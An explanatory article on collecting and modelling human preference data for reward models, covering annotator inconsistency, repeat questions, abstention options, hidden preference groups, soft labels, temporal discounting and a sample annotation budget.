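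The existing measurements are weak. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) tracked three groups of five annotators, with each group using a different answer format, and reports that quality declined less over long sessions with the format the paper proposes. With five people in a group, one tired or careless annotator could account for much of the difference.

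People may also answer differently when they know what their answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. This could make the data better or worse for a developer. If an annotator prefers a flattering reply but votes against it because she thinks chatbots shouldn't flatter, her vote is useful evidence of how chatbots should behave but misleading about what users enjoy.

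Asking annotators to confirm or explain their choices may not reveal any of these influences. In studies of choice blindness, researchers secretly swap a person's choice for the option they rejected, and many people fail to notice. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that annotators of preference data also failed to detect swapped preferences. Reward models trained on unstable labels showed no visible change on standard evaluation metrics.

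### When the answer ought to change

Some changes in context should change which reply people prefer. A beginner learning to program may need a reply that explains each line, while an expert may want only the code. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators compared replies to coding prompts on behalf of a user described to them. Their choices were supposed to depend on the description but not on the order of the replies, so the researchers randomised the order for half of the assignments and matched the answers back to the right models.

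Suppose 80% of annotators pick the explanatory reply for the beginner and 20% pick it for the expert. If the dataset omits the user descriptions, the votes split evenly and the reward model learns a reward gap of zero, which suits neither user. If the prompt includes the description, the model can learn a gap of 1.39 for the beginner and −1.39 for the expert. A developer can also record which side of the screen each reply appeared on, but should remove the effect of position before scoring new replies.

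Changes in wording are harder to classify than changes in position. Ghafouri and colleagues advise against treating "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" as equivalent, because the second adds a criterion. They accept "harmful" and "dangerous" as equivalent, though an annotator could reasonably call an insult harmful but not dangerous. Before counting a changed answer as an error, researchers have to decide whether the two questions mean the same thing to the people answering them. Interviewing a few annotators about how they understood each version could help.

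## What extra answers and repeats reveal that single forced choices cannot

Suppose 100 annotators each make one forced choice between two replies, and the votes split 50/50. Every annotator may see good reasons for both replies and be equally likely to pick either. Alternatively, fifty may firmly prefer one reply and fifty the other. Or nobody may have a preference, and they all picked a reply only because the screen required it.

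A reward model gives the two replies the same score in all three cases, but a developer should respond to each case differently. If people are torn, averaging their votes is reasonable. If there are two camps, they might want two differently tuned systems. If nobody has a preference, the developer needs a better question or more distinct replies. Saravanan and colleagues worked out which additional answers would distinguish these cases.

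### Three numbers behind one split

Their model describes each annotator's response to a query with two numbers. The first, m, is the chance that she prefers A minus the chance that she prefers B. The second, a, is the chance that she has no preference. Someone who always prefers A has m = 1 and a = 0. Someone who is torn has m = 0 and a = 0, while someone with no preference has m = 0 and a = 1. Three quantities then describe the whole group:

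- μ, the average of m, is the group's overall lean towards A.
- τ, the variance of m across annotators, is persistent disagreement.
- α, the average of a, is the share of answers with no preference behind them. It has nothing to do with the tie threshold in the Rao-Kupper model.

Saravanan and colleagues assume that people without a preference pick each option with equal probability in a forced choice. A's share of the votes is then (1 + μ)/2, whatever τ and α are. A 50/50 split therefore means that μ is 0, but (τ, α) could be (0, 0) if everyone is torn, (1, 0) if there are two firm camps, or (0, 1) if nobody has a preference.

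The votes do limit the other two numbers:

α ≤ 1 − |μ|

τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The first limit holds because a person who has no preference 30% of the time can lean towards one reply by at most 0.7. The second holds because m² is never larger than the size of m, which is at most 1 − a. The average of m² is therefore at most 1 − α, and the variance, which is that average minus μ², is at most 1 − α − μ². Every pair of values within these limits is possible.

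For a 60/40 split, μ is 0.2, so α can be anything up to 0.8 and τ anything up to 0.96 − α. The three populations described earlier for this split have very different values of τ and α. If everyone chooses A six times in ten, (τ, α) is (0, 0). With 60 firm supporters of A and 40 of B, it is (0.96, 0). With 20 firm supporters of A and 80 people who have no preference, it is (0.16, 0.8).

### Asking twice and allowing "no preference"

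Asking each person the same question twice reveals τ, the variance in people's long-run average answers. A choice of A is coded as +1 and a choice of B as −1. If one person's two answers are independent, the average of their product is m², where m is that person's long-run average answer. Across the group, the average product is μ² + τ, where μ is the average of m. Subtracting μ² leaves τ, which is the covariance between people's first and second answers.

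The same result takes a simpler form with disagreement rates:

disagreement between two people = (1 − μ²)/2

disagreement between one person's two answers = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

τ = 2 × (disagreement between people − disagreement within people)

Suppose two annotators disagree 35% of the time, and one annotator disagrees with herself 20% of the time. Then the variance from lasting differences between people is τ = 2 × (0.35 − 0.20) = 0.30. The 35% rate also implies that answers split about 77/23, so the variance of a single answer is 1 − μ² = 0.70. Lasting differences between people account for about 43% of that variance.

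Camps of different sizes can produce the same τ of 0.30. In one population with these rates, 59% of people always choose A and the other 41% choose it 44% of the time. In another, 85% lean towards A, 15% lean towards B, and everyone gives their usual answer 89% of the time. Asking a third time would begin to distinguish the two populations, since 63% of the first and 60% of the second would choose A all three times.

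The formula also works for averages over many queries if both rates cover the same queries. InstructGPT's annotators disagreed with each other 27.4% of the time, which alone is compatible with an average τ anywhere from 0 to 0.55. In the kidney experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, participants split 53/47 on one comparison, with an implied flip rate of 19%. That gives a τ of about 0.62, so most of the variation on that question came from lasting differences between participants.

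Repeating a forced choice cannot reveal α, because torn people and people with no preference both change their answers half the time. A "no preference" button measures α directly as the share of people who click it. The difference between the shares choosing A and B still gives μ. But the button cannot distinguish torn people from camps with firm preferences, since neither would click it.

| Population behind a 50/50 split | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | People who click "no preference" |
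|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is torn | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer therefore needs both repeats and the button to distinguish all three. In the example where 30 people prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 see no difference, the button gives μ = 0.2 and α = 0.6, but without repeats τ could be anything from 0 to 0.36.

Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a decision rule for developers. If α is above a threshold, the developer collects richer feedback. If only τ is above its threshold, the developer personalises. If neither is, the developer treats the disagreement as noise. They tested the rule on 360 simulated queries, divided equally among the three cases, with the same range of vote splits in each. Only the combination of repeats and abstentions reliably identified all three cases.

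All of the paper's experiments use synthetic answers generated from the model that the theorems assume. The experiments confirm the algebra and show that the estimates work with limited data, but they include no human answers or reward model training.

### When people do not fit the assumptions

The covariance measures τ correctly only if a person's two answers are independent, but remembering the first answer makes the second too similar to it. If annotators in the 35/20 example repeated a remembered answer on 20% of the queries, they would change their answers on 25% of the others, and the true τ would be 0.20 instead of 0.30.

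Changes of mind lower the estimate. If 10% of the people in two firm camps switch sides between the two askings, it falls from 1 to 0.8. Asking both times in one session avoids this, but a passing mood then gets mistaken for a lasting difference.

Even a correct τ does not show that people have different values. An annotator who reads "helpful" as "informative" will disagree persistently with others who read it as "comforting". Clearer instructions might remove that disagreement, and personalising the system would be the wrong response.

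Fair guessing is a stronger assumption. If people without a preference favour one reply, the lean that the developer observes is

observed lean = μ + cα

where c runs from −1 if they all pick B to 1 if they all pick A. When c is unknown, an observed 60/40 split no longer determines even μ, which could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.6. At the lower end, 40 people prefer B, nobody prefers A, and the other 60 have no preference but all click A. The reward model would then score A higher although everyone with an opinion preferred B.

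This extension assumes that all annotators have the same bias on a given query, but real annotators may have different habits. Suppose nobody has a preference, but half the annotators always click the left-hand reply and the other half always click the right-hand one. If A is on the left both times, the votes split 50/50 and nobody changes their answer. The estimated τ is then 1, the same as if half the annotators firmly preferred A and the other half firmly preferred B.

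Randomising the sides again each time the question is asked lowers the estimate to 0, the correct value. It does not correct for habits based on length. If half the annotators break ties by picking the longer reply and half by picking the shorter one, the estimate stays at 1.

A developer who also offers a "no preference" button to some annotators can sometimes detect such habits. In this example, the button gives α = 1 while the forced repeats give τ = 1, which violates the limit τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². Weaker habits could stay within the limit and go unnoticed.

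A more direct solution is to keep the "no preference" button on the screen both times the question is asked. Nobody then has to guess, and the covariance of the two answers, with "no preference" counted as 0, gives τ. The repeats also show whether the same people abstain each time. If 60% click the button each time, it could be the same 60% of people, or everyone could be clicking it 60% of the time. This method still assumes that people click the button only when they have no preference. The household surveys by Krosnick and colleagues suggest that some people would click it to avoid the work of choosing, which would make α too high.

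### Why three items can reveal groups that two cannot

Repeating a query shows how much lasting disagreement it produces, but not which annotators share tastes across queries. A developer who wants to build two systems, one for each group of annotators, needs to know who belongs to which group. Few datasets label the groups, so the developer has to infer them from the answers.

Suppose half of a population ranks three replies a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. In a second population, all six possible orders are equally common.

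| Result | Two opposed groups | All six orders equally common |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| a against c | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| b against c | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Favourite of three: a, b, c | 50%, 0%, 50% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

The two populations produce identical data if each person compares only one pair. If each person instead picks a favourite from all three options, nobody in the first population picks b, but a third of the second does.

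Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove a general version. They assume that a person's score for a reply is a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance and style, and that the weights differ between people. Suppose half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the same weights with every sign reversed. The two halves then have opposite preferences on every pair, so each pair splits 50/50, just as it would if nobody cared about any of the features. Asking each person about only one pair therefore cannot reveal the groups, however many people answer.

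Choices among three items can reveal groups with different preferences, even when people make mistakes. Suppose half of people give a, b and c scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. If each group follows the Plackett-Luce model, b is the favourite 12% of the time, compared with 33% if everyone is indifferent. Every pair splits evenly in both cases, so a single Plackett-Luce model fitted to the pairs would predict 33% in both. The 12% result violates the model's assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which makes a single set of scores inaccurate but also provides the evidence that there are groups.

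For the full result, Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a 2012 econometrics theorem by Fox and colleagues. Under this theorem, one favourite per person, chosen from three or more replies, is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, given unlimited people and three further conditions. Extreme weights must be rare enough, the features of the replies must vary freely, and the replies a person sees must not depend on that person's weights. The last condition can fail when annotators write their own prompts, since someone who wants religious comfort may ask for it and receive different replies from everyone else.

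Ternary preferences are a "necessity", as the paper's subtitle puts it, only when each person answers very few queries. Chidambaram and colleagues also show that a person's weights can be recovered from their choices on enough varied pairs. This takes at least as many pairs as features, which is manageable for five features but not for the thousands inside a language model.

They tested the theory with groups of simulated people, two of which had exactly opposite tastes. Each person chose once between two or three phrases from a personality questionnaire. An algorithm alternated between estimating each person's probable group and training a separate language model for each group. The table shows how often the best of these models predicted a group's choices.

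| Simulated group | One model for everyone | Groups inferred from pairs | Groups inferred from threes | True groups known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (30%) | 53.2% | 51.5% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
| Its opposite (30%) | 51.2% | 55.0% | 58.4% | 77.3% |
| Third (40%) | 66.6% | 65.1% | 63.4% | 71.0% |

Choices among three improved accuracy for the two opposed groups and lowered it slightly for the third. Weighted by group size, accuracy was 60.4% with choices among three and 58.0% with choices between two. Most of the accuracy gap to the models trained with known groups remained, although those models also had more data. The paper's settings list 256 test examples, which would give each figure a sampling error of about three points. When the items are equally good, a choice among three also provides about a third more information than a forced choice between two, so part of the gain may come from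 that extra information.

The word "ternary" has two meanings in this research. Chidambaram and colleagues use it for a choice among, or a ranking of, three items. Others, including Saravanan and colleagues, use it for three possible answers about two items, such as "A", "B" and "no preference". The claim that ternary data reveal hidden groups refers to the first meaning, so a developer who adds a tie button because of it will collect the wrong kind of data. Two groups with firm, opposing preferences would leave the button unused, and so would a crowd of people who each feel torn between the items, so the button would not distinguish the two cases.

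### Pooled pairs and the Borda count

Pooled pairs from people with different tastes still show how often one reply beats another. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a single set of scores can express these win rates if, for each prompt, the winning and losing replies are drawn independently from two distributions. A reply's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability as a winner to its probability as a loser.

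Developers can create preference pairs without any annotator's judgment by taking every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one. A Bradley-Terry model could fit these pairs perfectly, but its scores would describe how typical each reply is of the strong model.

A good fit doesn't show that people agree, either. In the example of two opposed groups, every pair splits 50/50, so equal scores for a, b and c fit the choices perfectly, and checking only the fit would not reveal the groups.

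If the groups are not exact opposites, pooling them can produce a ranking that most people in the data would reject. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) restates a result that Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell published in 2023 about "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as who is answering. With unlimited data, Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is here the share of comparisons a reply would win against alternatives drawn from the same pool.

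Suppose 60 people rank three replies in the order A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60/40, and B beats C every time. If each pair is compared equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%. The reward model therefore scores B about 0.3 above A, although 60 of the 100 people prefer A. With β = 0.1, the standard objective multiplies the odds of producing B rather than A by about 21.

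Choosing B may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 40 people rank A last. But the result depends on how often C appears among the sampled replies. If A and B are equally common and C makes up less than a fifth of the sample, A scores higher. A developer who generated enough extra replies like C would put B ahead, even though nobody's preferences had changed. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that preference training can apply a voting rule in this way even when its designers want to stay neutral.

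Shirali and colleagues looked for this sensitivity in Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated scores for the answers to 1,519 questions, separately for groups with different political leanings, then calculated Borda counts under different sampling rates. Changing the rates altered the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136 (9%). Respondents picked from lists of answers instead of comparing pairs, so these figures depend on the model used to estimate the scores.

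Shirali and colleagues also give an example in which the Borda count favours mediocre replies. One group gives short, medium and long summaries scores of 0, 1 and 4, a second gives them 4, 1 and 0, and a third gives them 0, 1 and 0. The medium summary has the lowest average score but the highest Borda count. However, it beats each of the others by only 50.3% to 49.7%, so a reward model would score all three almost equally. The main harm here is that the model's scores don't reflect how strongly the first two groups feel.

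### Linking answers from one annotator

Shirali and colleagues take the average score across people as the goal for a system that has to serve everyone, because scores have no natural zero. Adding the same amount to all of one person's scores can change which option is chosen under a rule such as "maximise the lowest score anyone gives", but it doesn't change how options rank by average score. They acknowledge that the choice of rule is also a social and political question.

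Anonymous pairs are not enough to find this average. Suppose there are three equally large groups, with score gaps between A and B of 4, −1.5 and −1.5. The average gap is 0.33 in favour of A, yet A gets only 45% of the votes. It would also get 45% if everyone had a gap of −0.2. A reward model trained on anonymous votes learns a gap of −0.2 in both cases.

Repeating a question distinguishes the two populations, because under Bradley-Terry a person with a larger gap answers more consistently. People would change their answers 21% of the time in the first population and 49% of the time in the second.

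Annotators do not have to answer exactly the same query twice for this to work. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers to different queries, linked only by the fact that one person gave both. They train a model to predict the two answers jointly, then use it to estimate what would happen if someone answered the same query twice. From this they calculate the variance of the score gap across people, V, and add it to the formula for A's share of the votes:

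P(A) ≈ σ(d) + ½σ″(d)·V

Here d is the average gap and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. The estimate of V starts from the same covariance that gives τ. Any dataset that records who gave each answer, as PRISM does, contains linked pairs.

The formula is an approximation that works best when disagreement is modest. For a 60/40 split with τ = 0.04, it raises the estimated gap from 0.41 to 0.42. For the 77/23 split with τ = 0.30, no gap in A's favour satisfies the formula, so a developer with strongly divided annotators would need another method.

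If people from every group answer every query, the average can be learned exactly. When three people from different groups answer independently, the odds that all choose A rather than all choose B are the exponential of the sum of their gaps. In the example, the sum is 4 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 1, so unanimous verdicts favour A by 2.7 to 1, even though B wins most of the individual votes. The three agree only about 4% of the time, however, so this method requires many answers.

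Shirali and colleagues prove that methods like DPO that train the language model directly on the answers cannot avoid this waste. With more than three groups, any such method that reliably finds the best average must ignore every query on which the groups disagree.

The unanimous method was tested on HH-RLHF prompts, using simulated groups that preferred long, short or medium-length text. It raised the reward model's agreement with the true average score from 89.6% to 93.9%, and that of a language model trained directly on the answers from 67.4% to 71.7%. The labels came from sampling each simulated group's answers repeatedly until all three agreed. Human annotators can't be resampled this way, so the test doesn't show how the method would perform with the few unanimous answers that people would provide.

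As a more practical alternative, they suggest training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the scores. This uses all the answers, but it needs enough linked data to identify the groups and more computing power to train the models.

Each of these methods infers how much people care from how consistently they answer. An annotator who always picks B because of a slightly neater layout would appear to have a strong preference, while one who cares deeply about both honesty and kindness, and wavers when they conflict, would appear nearly indifferent. Linking more answers to each annotator would give a more precise estimate of their consistency, but a developer would have to ask separately how much the choice matters to them.

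## Planning data collection and training on unstable answers

When developers repeat a question, they give up an answer they could have collected from a new annotator or about a new pair of replies. Whether the repeat is worthwhile depends on what they want to estimate.

### What a repeat costs

Suppose m annotators each answer the same query r times, where m now counts people instead of describing one person's lean. Code A as +1 and B as −1, and let μ and τ stand for the group's lean and its persistent disagreement, as before. The variance of the average answer is

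τ/m + (1 − μ² − τ)/(mr)

The term τ/m depends on which people happened to take part, so only adding people reduces it. The other term comes from each person's own inconsistency, and every extra answer reduces it, even from someone who has already answered.

With a 60/40 split (μ = 0.2) and τ = 0.36, asking 100 people once gives a variance of 0.0036 + 0.0060 = 0.0096. Asking 50 people twice also yields 100 answers, but the variance rises to 0.0072 + 0.0060 = 0.0132. The standard error of A's share of the votes increases from 4.9 to 5.7 percentage points. A developer who asked everyone twice would need 69 people and 138 answers to match the precision of 100 single answers.

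For a fixed total of N answers, the variance is (1 − μ² + (r − 1)τ)/N. Repeats therefore never improve the estimate of an average, and they make it worse unless τ is zero. They can still save money if new annotators are expensive. In this example, asking people twice is cheaper when recruiting someone costs more than 1.2 times as much as one answer. But an annotator who has finished one query can usually answer a different one, so recruitment costs rarely justify a repeat.

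Extra answers from other people also lose value quickly. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three datasets in which several people labelled emotions in conversations. In one dataset, the first extra label for an item reduced prediction error by 0.58 nats, a logarithmic unit, and the second by 0.22. Spreading a fixed budget over many items worked better than concentrating it on a few in all 15 budget settings, and significantly better in 14. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a similar result by Dorner and Hardt for comparisons, that under certain assumptions a large budget is better used on new items.

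Training a reward model is another reason to favour new pairs over repeats. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, which had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models. A reward-model dataset typically compares each reply only once, so the model has to learn from features shared by replies to different prompts. Unlike repeated comparisons, new prompts expose the model to more of those features.

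### What a small set of repeats can measure

Repeating a question helps show what one person prefers. If someone picks A 80% of the time, a single answer matches her usual choice 80% of the time, the majority of three answers 90%, and the majority of five 94%. In *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), people answered the same questions about snacks ten times, and most never changed their answers. Nine of them consistently ranked Fruit Snacks above 3 Musketeers and 3 Musketeers above M&M's, while six had the opposite order. Pooling one answer from each person could have made these people look indifferent.

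Repeats also measure reliability, and a few hundred are enough for a whole dataset. With 500 exact repeats and a flip rate of 20%, the 95% interval for the flip rate is about ±3.5 percentage points. Quadrupling the number of repeats only halves the interval's width. If 500 pairs of annotators also disagree 35% of the time, the estimate of average τ is 0.30 ± 0.11.

The same budget is too small to classify individual queries. Saravanan and colleagues calculated how much data guarantees the right choice between averaging votes, personalising and asking for richer feedback. For one query whose τ and α are at least 0.2 from their thresholds, a 95% guarantee takes about 3,800 repeated pairs, 15,300 single votes and 240 answers with an abstention option in the worst case. Their simulations used at most 64 repeats, 512 single votes and 64 answers with an abstention option per query, which is still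 far more than developers usually collect.

Small samples also bias τ downward if a developer estimates it from the covariance and the squared average vote. With ten single votes from a 60/40 population, the estimate is too low by 0.096 on average. Developers can avoid this bias by comparing disagreement between annotators with disagreement within annotators for groups of similar queries.

### Dropping, weighting and modelling unstable answers

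If 40 annotators always choose A, 20 always choose B and 40 choose at random, the votes split 60/40. The table shows the gap between A and B that a Bradley-Terry model learns from this pair alone, and when each treatment is appropriate.

| Treatment | Gap rA − rB | Appropriate if the forty |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | None | Show that the question itself was faulty |
| Keep only the majority's choice | Grows without limit | Should have chosen A |
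| Drop the forty annotators | 0.69 | Were not paying attention |
| Count their votes as half | 0.51 | Include careless and torn people |
| Use a soft label of 60% for A | 0.41 | Were torn between the replies |
| Model the forty as random clickers | 0.69 | Were not paying attention |

Dropping disputed pairs assumes that disagreement is mostly error. In *Diverging Preferences* (2025, first released in 2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues attributed over 75% of the disagreements in two datasets at least partly to factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. They found errors in the replies in only 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. They inferred these causes by reading the pairs and did not ask the annotators again, so some of the disagreement could still be ordinary inconsistency.

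Filtering can also make a reward model look better by removing the hardest cases. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments for quality, then kept only the 291 strong preferences among the remaining 821. Accuracy on those 291 is weak evidence of how well the model predicts close comparisons. HelpSteer2's exclusions had a similar effect.

The best evidence for filtering comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set barely improved the reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. But the experiment tested a whole curation process, so it doesn't show that removing disputed pairs caused the improvement.

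Dropping annotators who answer inconsistently could remove some of the most thoughtful ones, because inconsistency may not reflect carelessness. In the larger kidney study, Keswani and colleagues found less stable answers among people who considered more features and, to a lesser extent, among those who took longer.

Filtering out inconsistent annotators also requires many repeated questions per person. Someone who departs from her usual answer one time in five will change her answer to 32% of repeated questions, on average. If a developer repeats ten questions and drops everyone who changes at least five answers, she has a 19% chance of being dropped, while someone who clicks at random has a 38% chance of being kept. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering annotators changed some majority verdicts, but they tested simulated panels, not a reward model.

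Weighting is less drastic, but it still gives less influence to people who find a question difficult. The weighted loss did slightly better in the HelpSteer2 experiment, although its weights came from people's stated strength of preference rather than their consistency.

A developer can instead estimate how often each annotator clicks at random. If ε is that rate for one annotator, then

P(A) = ε/2 + (1 − ε)σ(rA − rB)

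Christiano and colleagues used this formula with ε fixed at 10% for everyone. Estimating ε separately for each annotator assumes that all annotators share the same scores and differ only in how carefully they apply them. An annotator with consistent minority tastes would therefore get a high ε, as if she were careless. Asking her the same questions again would reveal the mistake, because she would give the same answers.

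Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that every annotator is perfectly consistent and that all the randomness comes from differences between people, but they note that the same formula follows if the randomness occurs within each comparison. The formula therefore can't be used to tell which source of variation is present.

Evidence from another field, object detection in images, suggests that repeated answers are worth collecting only if the training method can use them. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) found that repeated labels were worthwhile only with methods that modelled several annotators. The loss from using them with ordinary methods was small.

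### How reward models score divided pairs

A soft label replaces the winner with the share of votes for each reply. If p is A's share and d the score gap, the loss is

−p · ln σ(d) − (1 − p) · ln σ(−d)

The loss on a soft label is the average loss over the separate votes, so training on soft labels gives the same scores as training on every vote, provided each pair has equal weight. Using soft labels assumes that the panel represents the intended users. They include everyone's answer, but they don't show whether a split comes from individuals who are torn or from groups that disagree.

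Diverging Preferences compared training reward models on every vote with training them on the majority's choice. It used MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and the individual ratings from HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about the winner in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs with only slight preferences or ties. Zhang and colleagues trained the reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

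When annotators disagreed about a pair of replies, the models often scored it as if they had agreed. A regression model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings scored the two replies 1.57 points apart on a five-point scale when annotators agreed on the better reply. The gap was 1.34 points when annotators strongly preferred opposite replies, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie.

Training on every vote instead of the majority label made the models less confident but didn't teach them which pairs divided annotators. On MultiPref, the average probability given to the higher-scoring reply fell from 79% to 67% when annotators agreed on a winner, and from 66% to 58% when they agreed on a tie. The researchers then treated a small gap between the two replies' scores as a sign of disagreement. They measured how well this worked by AUROC, the chance of ranking a random divided pair as more divisive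 than a random agreed one, where guessing gives 0.5. Models that gave each reply a single score got 0.40 to 0.49, whether they were trained on majority labels or on every vote.

Zhang and colleagues did better with a model that predicts both an average score and a variance for each reply. During training, a score difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, and one beyond 1.5 in either direction counts as a strong preference. When the average difference is zero, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a 68% probability of a tie. A standard deviation of 2 gives a 20% probability of a tie and a 45% probability of a strong preference, split equally between the two replies. A model that predicts only one score per reply would give the same scores in both cases.

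This model reached an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted individual choices about as accurately as Bradley-Terry. Another model, which predicted the full distribution of HelpSteer2 ratings, reached 0.65. Annotators were strongly divided on only about 55 to 75 pairs in each test, so the sampling error is around 0.04. The improvement is probably real, but a developer who used these predictions to remove pairs that divide annotators would also remove many pairs on which they agree.

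*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), a more recent study outside reward modelling, compared soft labels with label smoothing, which makes every label slightly less certain without collecting more votes. Smoothing treats all items alike, so unlike soft labels, it cannot teach a model which items are ambiguous. About ten annotators per item provided 87% to 95% of the benefit for matching people's answer shares, but ranking items by how uncertain people were took 20 to 50 annotators per item.

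### Adaptive questions when preferences change

Developers can collect fewer answers by choosing each query based on earlier answers. This often means asking about close comparisons, which people answer least consistently.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who changed their preferences during a survey of up to 50 comparisons. After 10, 20 or 30 comparisons, the simulated person either began considering only one feature, went from considering one feature to considering all of them, or adopted new weights. The study compared two adaptive methods with a baseline that picked comparisons at random. One adaptive method picked the comparison closest to a tie under its current estimate of the person's preferences. The other, a Bayesian method, picked the one expected to reduce its uncertainty most.

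Both adaptive methods were more accurate before the change. With five features, the Bayesian method often regained its lead within 10 to 20 comparisons. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, for the rest of the survey.

Suppose an annotator's early answers suggest that she cares equally about accuracy and warmth. An adaptive method then shows her pairs in which one reply is more accurate and the other is warmer by a similar amount. If she stops caring about warmth, she can easily pick the more accurate reply, and her choices reveal little about which pairs she now finds hard. The method also keeps using her old answers to choose new questions.

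The Bayesian method still beat random questions when the randomness affected only the final choice, but adaptive questions had little or no advantage when the weights varied from one comparison to the next. Constructed preferences could vary in this way.

The simulation changed preferences on a schedule, whereas real questions may themselves change people's preferences. An adaptive survey gives each annotator a different sequence of questions, so two people could form different preferences partly because they were asked different things. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that choosing pairs with small predicted score gaps and labeling more pairs in early rounds worked best, but its labels came from an artificial judge. Human annotators may not have settled on what matters by the early rounds.

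### Training that favours recent answers

If preferences drift over months, old answers can mislead even when people gave them carefully. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted DPO by multiplying the loss for each comparison by

γ^(T − t − 1)

Here T is the present, t is when the annotator answered, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest comparison has a weight of 1. With γ = 0.95 and monthly steps, an answer loses half its weight in about 13.5 months.

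Suppose a developer collects the same number of votes each month for 20 months. A wins 60% of them in the first ten months and 40% in the last ten, so the current gap is −0.41. The table shows what the model learns and how much statistical precision remains.

| Discount γ | Learned gap | Precision kept, as a share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 0 | 100% |
| 0.95 | −0.10 | 92% |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 44% |

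Discounting older answers more heavily tracks changing preferences more closely but wastes more data if preferences haven't changed. Son and colleagues report that their method beat ordinary DPO under drift and matched it without drift. They simulated the drift by switching between groups' survey answers or between the reward models that supplied the labels, so the tests didn't include annotators who changed their minds.

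Discounting older answers would also favour the wrong answers if people had become tired. A developer can reduce this risk by discounting over months rather than over minutes within a session. A change of annotators can also look like drift, so the developer needs to check whether the same people's answers changed.

### Which answer should count

Suppose an annotator chooses A on Monday and B on Thursday. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow the earlier answer, the later one, their average or something else.

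Son and colleagues favour recent preferences because they want the model to fit people's current preferences. This makes sense if the annotator has learned something, and Keswani and colleagues argue that she will lose trust in a system that misses such changes. But if she considered fewer features on Thursday because she was tired, Monday's answer is the better one to use. Thursday's answer is better if the question was unfamiliar on Monday and she was still working out what mattered.

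Bradley-Terry training averages a person's conflicting answers by default when both stay in the data. This is appropriate if their probability of choosing A has not changed. But if they always chose A until March and have always chosen B since, averaging wrongly treats them as indifferent between the two.

Asking an annotator to reconsider her two conflicting answers seems the fairest way to decide between them, because she can say whether she made a slip or changed her mind. Favoring the slower answer is a poor substitute, since participants in the kidney study took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. Reconsidering can also bias her choice, because people who expect to give reasons may choose what is easiest to justify, as Simonson's decoy experiment suggests.

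When a person's answers change without explanation, averaging them is a reasonable default. If several later answers confirm a switch, the developer should use the latest one instead. Asking people to reconsider is worth the expense when the choice has serious consequences, provided the developer keeps the original answers.

### A plan for 10,000 comparisons

A developer who wants a general reward model and can pay for 10,000 answers could have 100 annotators give 100 answers each, in two sessions of 50 at least a week apart. *Skywork-Reward-V2* puts the cost of an annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70, so at those rates the plan would cost $1,000 to $7,000.

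| Part of the plan | Different pairs | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs, one annotator each | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Calibration pairs, two annotators each | 500 | 1,000 |
| Exact repeats by one of those annotators | The same 500 | 500 |
| Repeats with sides swapped by the other | The same 500 | 500 |
| Panel pairs, 20 annotators each | 25 | 500 |

**Single answers.** Most of the budget goes to new pairs because of the variance formula and the emotion-labelling results. Reserving the other 525 pairs for measurement leaves 7,500 answers for training, so sampling error is about 15% higher than with 10,000 new pairs.

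**Answer options.** Annotators choose among "A much better", "A slightly better", "about equal", "B slightly better" and "B much better". Preston and Colman found good reliability with five-point scales, and the HelpSteer2 experiment gives some support for recording how strong a preference is. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that a forced choice records conflict or indifference as a decisive judgment. A separate "cannot judge" button distinguishes annotators who don't know enough to compare the answers from those who find them about equal. The developer should check whether people use this button more late in a session, as Krosnick and colleagues found with "no opinion".

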